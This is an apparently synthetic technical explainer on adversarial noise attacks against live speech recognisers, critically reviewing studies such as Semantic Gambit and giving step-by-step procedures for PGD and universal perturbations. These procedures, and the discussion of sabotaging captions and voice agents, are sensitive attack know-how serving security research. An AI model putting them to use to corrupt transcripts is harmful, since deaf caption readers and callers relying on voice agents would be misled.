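# Adversarial attacks on live speech recognition that predict upcoming speech

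## How live transcription works and how added noise misleads it

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of speech into text by computer. Dictation software can wait for a finished recording, but live captions and voice agents (programs that hold a spoken conversation with a caller) need a streaming recogniser, which outputs words while audio is still arriving and has little or no access to later audio. Like other neural networks, recognisers are vulnerable to inputs computed to make them fail. A faint sound of this kind, called a perturbation, can make most of a transcript wrong when mixed into clear speech, even though people in the room can still talk without difficulty.

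Researchers have computed noise that misleads speech recognisers on finished recordings since at least 2018. Live speech is harder to attack because the attacker has to choose the noise before hearing the words it will cover. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) predicted suitable noise from the last two seconds of sound. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added a language model's prediction of the coming words and called their attack Semantic Gambit. Both attacks exploit the way a recogniser turns sound into text.

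### One second of speech inside a recogniser

A microphone signal is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes Mistral AI's streaming recogniser. The recogniser first computes, every 10 milliseconds, how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, on a logarithmic scale, so one second of speech becomes 100 columns of 128 numbers. A neural network called the encoder turns these columns into 50 vectors per second, each computed from the present sound and a window of earlier sound. A small adapter then merges the vectors four at a time, leaving 12.5 per second. For each of these, the final stage, a text decoder, outputs one token, which is either a piece of a word or a placeholder where there is nothing to write yet.

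Other recognisers differ in the details. Wav2Vec 2.0, the main target of Xie and colleagues, has no spectrogram stage and learns its features from the raw samples. But all of them compute text probabilities from the samples through mostly smooth arithmetic, so an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how a tiny change in each of the 16,000 samples would alter the probability of each output, and needs little more than that to mount an attack.

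### Three ways to write out the text

The encoder produces far more vectors than the transcript has letters or words, so the system must determine which vectors yield text. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) lists three common designs for this.

The oldest method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC recogniser labels every frame with a character or a blank, then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. The frame labels H H – E – L L – L O O, where the dash is the blank, first become H – E – L – L O and then HELLO. Without the blank between the two runs of L, the result would be HELO. Many frame sequences can produce the same text, so the text's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose the speaker says the letter A over two frames. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, and the blank takes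 the rest. The sequences A A, A – and – A all produce the text A, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.42 and 0.12, so the text has probability 0.72. During training, engineers adjust the network to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability (here 0.33). Given the audio, each label is independent of the others, so *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015) describes a CTC network as lacking a language model. That description may fit newer networks less well, because their encoders combine information across frames and can learn regularities of language.

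A transducer keeps the blank and the frame-by-frame timing but removes the independence by adding two smaller networks, which *Exploration of End-to-End ASR for OpenSTT* (2020) calls the predictor and the joiner. The predictor summarises the labels already written, and the joiner combines that summary with the encoder's current output to choose the next label. After "thank", the predictor can raise the odds of "you" before much of that word's sound has arrived. A transducer suits live use because it moves through the audio from left to right.

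An encoder-decoder recogniser writes text one token at a time, conditioning each token on the audio and the text written so far. An attention mechanism picks out the parts of the audio that matter for the next token, with no fixed link between audio frames and letters. OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known example. In several recent systems, the decoder is a large language model adapted to accept audio. Voxtral Realtime combines conditioning on earlier text with a fixed output rate. Its decoder began as Mistral's text model Ministral 3B, so it conditions on earlier text, but it emits exactly one token per 80 milliseconds of sound.

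### What streaming adds

A recogniser for finished recordings can use the end of a sentence to settle a doubtful word near its beginning, but a streaming recogniser has to decide sooner. It processes audio in chunks and may wait for a fixed amount of later audio, called the look-ahead, before it commits to a word. NVIDIA's *nemotron-speech-streaming-en-0.6b*, an English transducer that the company updated in March 2026, offers four chunk sizes. At each step it processes one 80-millisecond frame together with 0, 1, 6 or 13 later frames, giving chunks of 80, 160, 560 or 1,120 milliseconds. The user picks the size when running the model, without retraining it.

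Live transcription software may change words it has already displayed. *X-Talk* (2025), a design for spoken dialogue systems, makes recognisers built for whole recordings imitate streaming by repeatedly transcribing the growing recording and replacing each transcript with the next. The Alibaba system that Bian, Chen and colleagues describe in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) uses two models. In the first pass, a streaming model writes provisional text for immediate display. When the utterance ends, a larger model processes all of its audio in a second pass and overwrites the provisional text. The system's successor keeps the second pass, according to *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). An attacker can therefore confuse someone reading live captions by adding noise that spoils only the first pass, but the noise must spoil the second pass as well to corrupt the stored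 record.

A voice agent must also decide when the speaker has finished, usually with a timer that starts at each silence. Li and Shi (2026) report in *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* that deployed timers run for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, whereas people in conversation leave a median gap of about 200. A shorter timer would cut speakers off, because pauses within a turn often last longer than the gaps between turns. For example, a caller reading out a phone number pauses after each group of digits, and a short timer would end the turn partway through the number. *Next-Turn* (2026) also treats silence alone as an unreliable sign. Li and Shi trained a small recogniser to emit an end-of-turn token among the words once they form a complete thought and at least 0.3 seconds of silence have passed. On their benchmark, it detected 97% of turn endings at a median delay of 0.39 seconds, with 0.3 false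 alarms per minute of speech. Because the same network produces the words and the timing, noise that alters the words could plausibly also make such an agent interrupt its caller or leave the caller waiting, but Xie and colleagues measured only the effect on the words.

### Counting errors, and the price of speed

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Align the transcript with what the speaker said, count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number N of words spoken:

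WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "please move my flight to Friday morning" and the transcript reads "please remove my flight Friday morning warning". There is one substitution (remove), one deletion (to) and one insertion (warning), so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. The WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. If the caller says "stop" and the transcript reads "it stop up", the WER is 200%. The measure also ignores meaning, so a missing "to" counts as much as a missing "not".

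The two ways of averaging WER over many utterances give different results under attack. Suppose a five-word utterance and a twenty-word utterance each have four errors. Pooling all the words gives 8/25, or 32%, while averaging the two rates of 80% and 20% gives 50%. At the strongest setting of Semantic Gambit, Xie and colleagues report 35.6% by pooling words and 49.6% by averaging rates. Their noise lasts three seconds, so it covers most of a short utterance but only a small part of a long one. The pooled figure is the better measure of how much of a body of speech the attack destroys.

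Makers use WER to show how much a shorter delay reduces accuracy. The rows below come from different tests, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Recogniser | Test speech | Delay and WER | WER without streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Voxtral Realtime* (Mistral AI) | FLEURS, 13 languages | 240 ms: 10.80%; 480 ms: 8.72%; 2,400 ms: 6.73% | 5.90% (the company's offline model) |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | eight English collections | 80 ms: 8.43%; 160 ms: 7.67%; 560 ms: 7.07%; 1,120 ms: 6.93% | not listed |
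| Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR (Bian and colleagues) | internal English tests | 400 ms: 13.38% | 11.78% |

The stated delays measure slightly different things. Mistral's is the minimum time between a sound and its text, NVIDIA's is the length of a chunk, and Alibaba's 400 milliseconds follows from the chosen chunk and look-ahead. Alibaba also measured the time from the end of a spoken unit to its appearance on the screen, which was below 300 milliseconds on a data-centre processor in the fastest configuration. Still, all three makers offer useful transcription with well under a second of delay.

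Shorter chunks reduce accuracy more on some kinds of speech than on others. When the chunk shrinks from 1,120 to 80 milliseconds, Nemotron's WER rises from 11.73% to 18.29% on recorded meetings, but only from 2.32% to 2.80% on LibriSpeech, a collection of clean audiobook readings. Both attacks were tested mainly on LibriSpeech, so their clean baselines come from easy material. Accuracy also depends on the recogniser's design. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) fed chunks to Parakeet, an NVIDIA model for whole recordings, and got a WER of 9.22% at best, against 7.28% for Nemotron at a quarter of the delay. In Semantic Gambit, Xie and colleagues set their noise to three seconds on the ground that streaming systems typically work in chunks of about that size, but this is doubtful because NVIDIA's longest chunk is little more than a third of that.

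### Computing a perturbation

Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting the network to lower its loss on known recordings. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the sound to raise the loss. Write x for the speech, y for its correct transcript, M for the recogniser, L for the loss and δ (delta) for the added noise. The attacker looks for

the δ that maximises L(M(x + δ), y), provided that the size of δ stays at or below ε,

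where ε (epsilon) is a loudness limit. In the two-frame example above, suppose the noise lowers the probability of A in the first frame from 0.6 to 0.2. The probability of the correct text then falls from 0.72 to 0.44 and the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.82. The blank is now the likelier label in both frames, and the letter vanishes from the transcript.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss instead of descending it:

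1. Add the current noise to the recording, run the recogniser and compute the loss against the correct transcript.
2. Compute the gradient, a list that gives, for every audio sample, how fast the loss would change if that sample rose slightly.
3. Move the noise a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient.
4. If the noise now exceeds the loudness limit, shrink it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
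5. Repeat.

Xie and colleagues ran 40 rounds of PGD, with each step a fifth of the limit. PGD needs the finished recording and is slow. Chiquier and colleagues measured at least 3.13 seconds of computing for two seconds of speech. Live attacks therefore do the optimisation beforehand.

PGD gives only a rough estimate of the most damage an attacker could do with full knowledge of the speech, though researchers often treat it as an upper limit. The method can stop at a local peak, and it raises the loss, which only approximates the number of wrong words. Results also depend on how much of the speech the noise covers. Chiquier and colleagues applied PGD to whole utterances and reached a WER of 94.5% on Wav2Vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues confined the noise to three seconds and used a different loudness limit. Their PGD attacks reached a WER of at most 17.0% on a large version of the same recogniser,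 less than half the highest WER from their own attack.

### How loud is 20 decibels?

The usual loudness limit is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the noise. Energy here is the sum of the squared samples:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech energy / noise energy), in decibels (dB)

At 20 dB the logarithm equals 2, so the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. To find the limit for the noise, an attacker divides the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of the speech, a kind of average, by 10^(SNR/20). If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the limit at 20 dB is 0.05/10, or 0.005. If the computed noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.02, the attacker multiplies every sample by 0.25 to meet the limit. At 10 dB the noise would have about a third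 of the speech's amplitude, and at 0 dB the two would be equal.

Xie and colleagues evaluate every attack at an SNR of 20 dB. They prefer SNR to the bounds common in image research because, they argue, those bounds match human hearing poorly. But SNR is itself one of those bounds, scaled to the energy of the speech, and it ignores whether the noise falls under a loud vowel or in a silence between words. An SNR of 20 dB therefore does not guarantee that the noise is inaudible. Chiquier and colleagues limited each noise sample to 0.8% of the loudest speech sample and compared the result to a quiet air conditioner. If the average amplitude of speech is a tenth of its peak, which is a rough guess, their limit gives an SNR of at least 22 dB, so the two studies allow noise of roughly similar loudness.

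The damage from added noise depends much less on its loudness than on whether it changes the audio in the ways that most affect the recogniser's output. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Chiquier and colleagues trained their attack against, had a WER of 11.3% on clean speech. Random noise within the 0.8% limit raised it to 12.8%, and random noise with more than twelve times the amplitude raised it to 47.1%. PGD noise within the 0.8% limit raised it to 100.9%. Xie and colleagues likewise found that random noise at 20 dB changed the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0 by at most 0.2 points.

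### What attackers know and what they want

To compute those directions, an attacker needs the recogniser's network and parameters. An attacker with white-box access has both and can calculate gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send audio and read the transcript, and may have no contact with the system before the attack. Black-box attackers usually train the noise against a surrogate, a different recogniser that they do have, and hope it also works on the target. The noise partly carries over. When Xie and colleagues trained an attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, the noise produced a WER of 35.6% on that recogniser and 19.1% on HuBERT, a CTC recogniser of similar build. Clean speech gave about 2% on both. Many commercial services keep their parameters private, so the 19.1% figure is more relevant to them, though it still assumes a surrogate similar in design to the target.

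Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chooses, such as a command. It lowers the loss for that sentence and succeeds only if the recogniser outputs it. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true sentence and succeeds with any wrong output. Most live attacks on transcription are untargeted, because forcing the recogniser to output one exact sentence requires overriding particular sounds that the attacker has not yet heard.

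Saboteurs might use these attacks to spoil the captions of a public meeting or make a voice agent mishandle a call. Xie and colleagues worry most about people who depend on spoken communication and have little means of checking a transcript. A deaf person reading captions is just as vulnerable. Speakers might also use the attacks to protect their own privacy. Chiquier and colleagues built their system so that people could talk normally in a room where a device might be transcribing them.

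The WER an attack needs depends on its purpose. A transcript with a WER of 35% still has most of its words right, and an eavesdropper could probably follow the subject of the conversation, so a speaker who wants privacy needs a far higher rate. Someone sabotaging a voice agent may need only one wrong digit in an account number.

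## What a real-time attacker can know, and by when

A live attacker has to obey the causal constraint: the noise may depend only on audio already heard. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, stated the rule for any system with streaming input, including speech recognisers and trading software. Write x(t) for sample t of the speech, r(t) for the noise added to it, and d for the number of samples that go by while the attacker computes and emits the noise. Then

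r(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t − d − 1)) for t > d + 1, and r(t) = 0 before that,

where g is the attacker's noise generator. At 16,000 samples per second, a delay of 10 milliseconds makes d equal to 160. The noise at sample 16,000, one second into the speech, can then depend on samples 1 to 15,839 and on nothing later.

In this version the attacker never stops listening. Xie and colleagues instead fix one moment, the causal barrier, after which the attacker uses no new audio. The attacker hears a prefix of length P, spends a delay τ (tau) on computing, and then plays noise over a target window of length Δ:

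δ(t) = f(x(1), …, x(P)) for t from P + τ to P + τ + Δ.

Gong and colleagues' rule lets every noise sample draw on audio that is only d samples old. With a fixed barrier, the attacker's newest audio ages over the window and is τ + Δ old by the last noise sample. The system of Chiquier and colleagues falls in between. It takes in two seconds of speech, allows half a second for the delay, plays half a second of noise, and repeats the cycle, so its newest audio is never more than about a second old.

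### The timing of one sentence

People read aloud at about 2.7 words a second. Suppose that a caller says "please move my flight to Friday morning because the meeting in Boston starts at noon", and that every word takes the same time. The attacker uses a prefix of one second, a delay of 0.66 seconds and a target window of three seconds.

| Stage | Time | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0 to 1.00 s | please move, most of "my" |
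| Delay | 1.00 to 1.66 s | the end of "my", flight, half of "to" |
| Target window | 1.66 to 4.66 s | the rest of "to", Friday morning because the meeting in Boston, half of "starts" |
| After the attack | 4.66 to 5.56 s | the end of "starts", at noon |

The attacker hears two or three words, nearly two more pass before its noise can start, and it then has to disturb about eight that it has not heard. A forecast made from "please move my" must first cover "flight to" before it reaches any words the noise can affect. Xie and colleagues limit their language model to 15 tokens because that is the median number in three seconds of LibriSpeech. But the forecast starts where the prefix ends, so with a delay of 0.66 seconds it would typically run out before the last fifth of the window.

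Xie and colleagues measured the 0.66 seconds as their system's average time on a data-centre processor, and the language model accounts for nearly all of it. The figure excludes the time to record the speech and play the noise. Chiquier and colleagues needed only 14 milliseconds to compute their noise but set the delay to half a second to leave time for recording and playback. That allowance may have been more than was needed, but adding it to the 0.66 seconds would bring the total above one second, the longest delay that Xie and colleagues tested.

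The highest WER reported for Semantic Gambit, 35.6%, comes from a test with a one-second prefix and no delay, which no real attacker could achieve. The tests that included a delay are a better guide to a live attack. With the same prefix, the WER was 16.3% at a delay of half a second and 18.9% at one second.

### Waiting leaves less speech to disturb

An attacker who listens for longer learns more about the utterance but can disturb less of it, because noise cannot change words that the recogniser has already received. Gong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between observation and action. To disturb the whole utterance, an attacker must start before hearing any of it.

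The best time to start the noise is usually somewhere between the beginning of the utterance and its end. Suppose an utterance has 27 words and lasts ten seconds, and that noise spoils 20% of the words it covers if chosen without listening, 35% if chosen after one second, and 60% if chosen after seven. If the attack itself adds no delay, starting immediately spoils 5.4 words, starting after one second spoils 8.5, and starting after seven spoils 4.9. In one example from Gong and colleagues' attack on one-word commands, the generator's estimates settled only after half the speech had passed, by which time it had already emitted three of its five bursts of noise.

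Xie and colleagues do not measure this trade-off. Their target window always lasts three seconds, and they leave out any utterance too short to contain the prefix, the delay and the full window. A longer prefix therefore never reduces the attacker's coverage in their results, but it does shrink the test set, from 1,850 utterances in the quickest configuration to 859 in the slowest. More than half of the utterances that the quickest attacker could cover for three seconds are too short for the slowest to do the same.

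Delay leaves less of the speech under attack and makes the speech to be predicted less certain. Chiquier and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They trained a generator for zero delay, played its noise progressively later, and corrected the WER for the shorter stretch of speech under attack. The corrected WER still fell, though not severely, and they concluded that the generator had learned to predict features of the coming speech. But the delayed noise was still designed for an earlier moment, so the test mainly measures the effect of mistiming. If a generator were trained for the longer delay, it could design noise for the moment when it plays, and the WER might fall less.

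### Three levels of knowledge

Xie and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the utterance x the noise generator can use, written H(x). With perfect information, H(x) = x, so the attacker has the whole recording, as PGD requires. With hidden information, H(x) is empty, and the attacker plays a universal perturbation, which is one noise pattern computed in advance for every utterance. With partial information, the attacker has the prefix. Communications engineers draw the same distinctions. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012) studies a jammer who sees a transmission bit by bit, and contrasts it with jammers who know none or all of the message.

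More knowledge cannot weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker can ignore what it knows. But the attacks that researchers build may not improve with more knowledge. For example, with a one-second prefix and no delay, Xie and colleagues' universal perturbation produced a WER of 17.4%, slightly above the 17.0% from PGD.

An attacker who knows only the prefix should choose the noise with the highest average loss over everything the speaker might say next, weighted by probability. Chiquier and colleagues call this hedging the bet, and their generator predicts the noise without predicting the speech first. Suppose the speaker has said "see you tomorrow" and will next say either "morning" or "evening". One noise pattern always spoils "morning" and never spoils "evening", while a compromise pattern spoils either word 60% of the time. If the two words are equally likely, the compromise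 succeeds more often, at 60% against 50%. If "morning" has a probability of 0.9, the specialised pattern succeeds more often, at 90% against 60%. A forecast helps the attacker when it makes one continuation likely enough to justify specialised noise.

### Does a forecast get round the limit?

Xie and colleagues justify the use of a language model with their Proposition 1. Under this proposition, an attack is admissible if the attacker can compute H(x) from the audio up to the barrier, so any function of that prefix is also allowed. This includes a transcript of the prefix and a language model's forecast based on that transcript. The argument is correct and follows directly from the definition.

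The proposition restricts the inputs to the computation but not how long it takes, so it would allow an attacker to turn the forecast into synthetic speech and run PGD on the result. At the PGD speed that Chiquier and colleagues measured, the speaker would say more than eight words before the noise for two seconds of speech was ready. The limit on computing time comes from the delay τ.

One step in the experiments breaks the causal constraint. Xie and colleagues scale the noise to exactly 20 dB below the speech in the target window, but a live attacker cannot know the energy of that speech in advance. They argue that an estimate from earlier audio would be accurate enough. In their check on 1,263 utterances, the estimate was off by 1.3 dB at the median and 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile. An error of 3.4 dB makes the noise amplitude about 1.5 times too high or too low. This leak of future information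 is small, but the check used three seconds of earlier audio, and an estimate from one second would probably be rougher.

The larger claim is that the forecast "breaks the information barrier not by hearing more, but by knowing more". A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, contradicts the first part. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, no function t can increase it:

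I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The forecast is made by transcribing the prefix and predicting what comes next, so it contains at most as much information about the speech in the target window as the prefix does. Semantic Gambit gives its generator the forecast and acoustic features of the prefix, but together they contain no more information about that speech than the prefix does. Choosing the language model's words partly at random adds no information, because the random choices are unrelated to what the speaker will say.

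The theorem leaves room for forecasts to be useful because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. In principle the encrypted text holds as much information as the plain text, but a reader can use it only after decryption. They define usable information as the improvement in prediction that X allows when the predictor must come from a limited set of models:

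usable information = (lowest average loss without X) − (lowest average loss with X).

Suppose a speaker says either "thank you" or "excuse me", with equal probability. The second word carries one bit of uncertainty, which hearing the first word removes. A noise generator too simple to recognise words in audio can still only guess the second word, so the audio gives it no usable information. A written forecast that is always right would give it one bit, and a forecast that is right nine times in ten would give it 0.53 bits. The imperfect forecast contains less information about the second word than the audio does, but it gives the generator far more information that it can use.

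Researchers have made the same point about training data. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that computing a feature from an input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists three apparent paradoxes, one of which is the rule that deterministic transformations cannot add information. It traces the paradoxes partly to the assumption of unlimited computing power.

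The second part of the claim, "knowing more", is fair. To predict speech from a prefix, an attacker needs a language prior, meaning knowledge of which continuations are likely, and this has to come from earlier training. The generator in Semantic Gambit has 7.3 million parameters and was trained on about 28,500 recordings. Llama 3 8B, the language model that writes the forecasts, has about a thousand times as many parameters and was trained on a vast amount of text. An acoustic-only attack also has a language prior, since its generator learns which sounds tend to follow others in the training recordings, but this prior is much poorer.

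If this account is right, a much larger acoustic-only generator with enough training speech could in principle do without the written forecast. Xie and colleagues gave their acoustic-only generator the same design as the full one, so their comparison does not test this. The account also implies that forecasts help least where speech is least predictable. After "my account number is", a language model can predict that digits will follow, but not which ones.

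A possible exception is a language model trained on the text the speaker is reading, which could hold information about the coming speech that the prefix lacks. The books in LibriSpeech are in the public domain, and such books are common in training text. If Llama 3 was trained on some of the same books, its forecasts in these experiments may be better than they would be for a private telephone call.

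### Text has no special protection from the noise

Proposition 2 is a further reason to prefer text. Xie and colleagues observe that the attacker's noise changes any audio recorded after it starts, while the transcript and forecast stay the same. They treat this invariance as central to their method.

Proposition 2 compares text generated before the noise started with audio recorded after it. Audio recorded before the noise started is also unaffected, and the acoustic-only attack in the same experiments uses that audio, so the proposition cannot explain why one attack does better than the other. A stored forecast can also be wrong even if the noise doesn't change it, as a forecast about a flight would be if the caller in the timeline example said "please move my appointment".

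If the attacker updated its transcript during the attack, the transcript could be more easily corrupted than the audio. Semantic Gambit transcribes the prefix with the target recogniser, and its noise is designed to make that recogniser fail. An attacker that transcribed the noisy sound in the same way would spoil its own transcript. It would need to remove the noise first or use a recogniser that the noise does not affect.

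### Can the attacker hear through its own noise?

The fixed barrier rests on the assumption that the attacker cannot recover the clean speech from the noisy sound. Xie and colleagues write the noisy sound as w = x + δ, where x is the clean speech and δ is the noise. They assume that nobody can invert the noise's effect on the physical channel, so the clean speech is lost and the history of w leaves more uncertainty about x than the clean history would.

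Their own equation suggests otherwise. Before the barrier there is no noise, so w equals x. After the barrier, the attacker knows δ, having computed it from the prefix, and can recover the speech by subtraction:

x(t) = w(t) − δ(t).

If the sound is simply the speech plus the attacker's noise, the attacker can subtract the noise, so the noisy history holds as much information as the clean one. An attacker who mixes the noise into a digital call doesn't need to subtract anything, because they receive the clean speech before mixing.

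A room is harder. The loudspeaker, the walls and the microphone all alter the noise on its way, so the attacker's microphone records

w = x + (δ as altered by the room) + background sound.

The attacker knows δ but has to estimate the alteration. Speakerphones solve a similar problem when they remove the distant caller's voice from their microphone signal, though they leave some residue. The amount of residue an attacker could tolerate depends on where its equipment is. Suppose the attacker's microphone is beside the loudspeaker and picks up the noise as loudly as the speech, while at the target's microphone the noise is 20 dB below the speech. Removing 99% of the noise energy would give the attacker an SNR of 20 dB, at which speech is easy to follow. Xie and colleagues' assumption would hold if the loudspeaker overloaded the attacker's microphone, because the recording would permanently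 lose parts of the waveform.

Earlier work made the opposite assumption. Gong and colleagues define the attacker's observations as the clean samples, and Chiquier and colleagues give their generator clean past speech even for moments when its own noise would have been playing. Both assumptions are too favourable to an attacker in a room. *Codes against Online Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and Langberg, 2008) analyses a "jam-or-listen" adversary who can either corrupt a symbol or eavesdrop on it. This is close to the strict version of the rule that Xie and colleagues adopt.

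An attacker that can hear speech while playing its own noise has a much easier task. With a fixed barrier and a delay of 0.66 seconds, the last of the noise in a three-second window plays 3.66 seconds after the attacker's newest audio, or about ten words later. With continuous listening, the same attacker could compute its noise in blocks of 0.7 seconds, and the gap would never exceed about 1.4 seconds, or four words. It could also play a universal perturbation while listening to the prefix, so the opening words would no longer be left untouched. Assuming that the attacker cannot listen while it plays noise makes live attacks look harder than they may be. It may also make the forecast look more valuable, because an attacker with fresh audio has less need to predict ten words ahead.

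### Theory on attacks that nobody can take back

Research on jamming shows how much an attacker can lose by not knowing the future. In the main model of *Codes against Online Adversaries*, a jammer sees each symbol as the sender transmits it and may change up to a fraction p of them. When the symbols come from a large enough alphabet, a sender can transmit no faster against this jammer than against one who knows the whole message in advance. For messages made of bits, *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* (2009) proves that the rate is at most

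the smaller of 1 − H(p) and 1 − 4p, and zero once p exceeds 0.25,

where H(p) is here the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability p. If the jammer may flip one bit in five, at most 0.2 bits of message get through per transmitted bit. If it may flip more than a quarter, reliable communication is impossible, just as it would be against a jammer who knew everything.

These results are not directly about speech. The jammer sees the current symbol before deciding whether to change it, whereas the speech attacker has to act on sounds that have not yet arrived. A jammer delayed by its own computation would be a closer match, but *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* leaves the effect of that delay as an open problem. The theory also assumes that the sender designs the code to resist jamming, which a person talking to a recogniser does not do.

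A different line of theory asks when to attack. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who watches n items go by and may attack only k of them, perhaps because each attack risks detection. Every choice is irrevocable. They show that this is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, works as follows:

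1. Let the first part of the stream pass and note the k items that would have been easiest to attack.
2. For each later item, compare it with the weakest item on the list.
3. If the new item is at least as easy to attack, attack it and put it on the list in place of the weakest.
4. Stop after k attacks.

The benchmark is an ideal attacker who sees the whole stream first. An attacker allowed only one attack can be guaranteed at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the ideal attacker's value. For long streams, VIRTUAL+ guarantees at least 42.7% with two attacks and 47.7% with four. If the attacker has only a surrogate model to judge which items are easy, the guarantee is multiplied by γ (gamma), a lower bound on the chance that an item truly among the best k also ranks among the best k on the surrogate. With γ at 0.8, the guarantee for two attacks would be about 34%.

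Choosing the right inputs to attack can matter more in practice than these guarantees suggest. Mladenovic and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained to resist such attacks, and could alter at most 100 images per stream. PGD noise succeeded on 39% of images chosen at random and 97% of images chosen using VIRTUAL+.

A speech attacker might use a rule of this kind to save its noise for the moments when a recogniser is easiest to mislead. But VIRTUAL+ inspects each item before deciding, and by the time a speech attacker has heard enough of a word to judge it, it is too late to disturb that word. The guarantees for VIRTUAL+ also assume that items come in random order, whereas in speech the earlier words give the attacker some warning of what comes next.

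## Perturbations fixed in advance or predicted from sound

The simplest way to obey the causal constraint is to use a universal perturbation, which is fixed in advance. The attacker then needs no microphone and does no computing during the attack, but the same pattern has to work on sentences the attacker knows nothing about. Acoustic-only attacks predict suitable noise from the sound of the speech so far, without using any text. They take more effort, so they are worth building only if they do more damage than a fixed pattern of the same loudness.

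### One pattern for every utterance

Ordinary PGD raises the loss for a single recording. To build a universal perturbation, an attacker looks for

the δ that maximises the average of L(M(x + δ), y) over many recordings x,

under the same kind of loudness limit. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, computed such patterns for Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings. They measured damage by the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters in the way that WER counts wrong words. An attack succeeded if it changed the recogniser's transcript by more than half its length. Their method builds the pattern up gradually:

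1. Start with silence as the pattern.
2. Add the pattern to the next recording and transcribe the result. If more than half the transcript has changed, go on to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, use gradient steps to find a small extra noise that pushes this recording past the halfway mark.
4. Add the extra noise to the pattern, and clip any sample that exceeds the loudness limit.
5. Keep going through the recordings until the pattern succeeds on a chosen share of a separate set.

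Noise added to the pattern to help with one recording can make it work worse on another, so the method needs repeated passes over the recordings. The finished pattern lasts about nine seconds. Neekhara and colleagues tested it on recordings not used to build it and on a recogniser of a different design, based on WaveNet.

| Peak of the noise, relative to the peak of the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
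|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 56.1% | not reported |
| 1.2% | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 1.6% | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 2.4% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 3.2% | 88.2% | 63.3% |

Raising the noise above 2.4% did not increase the success rate further on DeepSpeech, but on WaveNet the rate was still rising steeply. An attacker without access to the target's network can therefore partly compensate with louder noise.

One sound can spoil the transcripts of thousands of different sentences. Neekhara and colleagues suggest this happens because the boundaries between right and wrong transcripts run in similar directions around different recordings. This is plausible, since a recogniser processes every recording with the same network, and a sound that disrupts an early stage of that network will do so whatever the speaker is saying.

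### The design of the recogniser changes what fails

DeepSpeech uses CTC, one of the three common recogniser designs. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) compared the three designs using recognisers that shared the same encoder and differed only in the stage that produces the text. They computed four-second universal patterns for each recogniser. In the targeted tests, they either mixed the pattern into the start of the speech or placed it before the speech, and it had to produce an empty transcript whatever the speaker said. In the untargeted test, any error counted. The results below are for the cleaner of their two LibriSpeech test sets.

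| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Empty transcripts, noise mixed in | Empty transcripts, noise placed before | WER with untargeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 4.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 76.0% |
| Transducer | 2.6% | 14.7% | 41.2% | 87.5% |
| CTC | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 106.1% |

The encoder-decoder recogniser failed because its attention mechanism focused on the noisy opening. It wrote the attacker's text and ended the transcript without reaching the rest of the speech. The other two designs move through the audio frame by frame, so they resume transcribing when the noise ends. Against the transducer, mixed-in noise rarely worked on utterances longer than the four seconds it covered. Noise placed before the speech worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suspect that this noise leaves the transducer's memory of earlier output, which a CTC recogniser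 lacks, in a bad state.

The order reverses with untargeted noise, and the CTC recogniser does worst. Targeted noise meant to produce an empty transcript must cause the wrong label on every frame that should carry a letter, including the frames after the noise. Untargeted noise needs to change only one letter to make a word wrong, and a CTC recogniser has little language modelling with which to correct it. People sabotaging live captions are usually satisfied with any errors, so the CTC design's resistance to targeted noise does little to protect captions.

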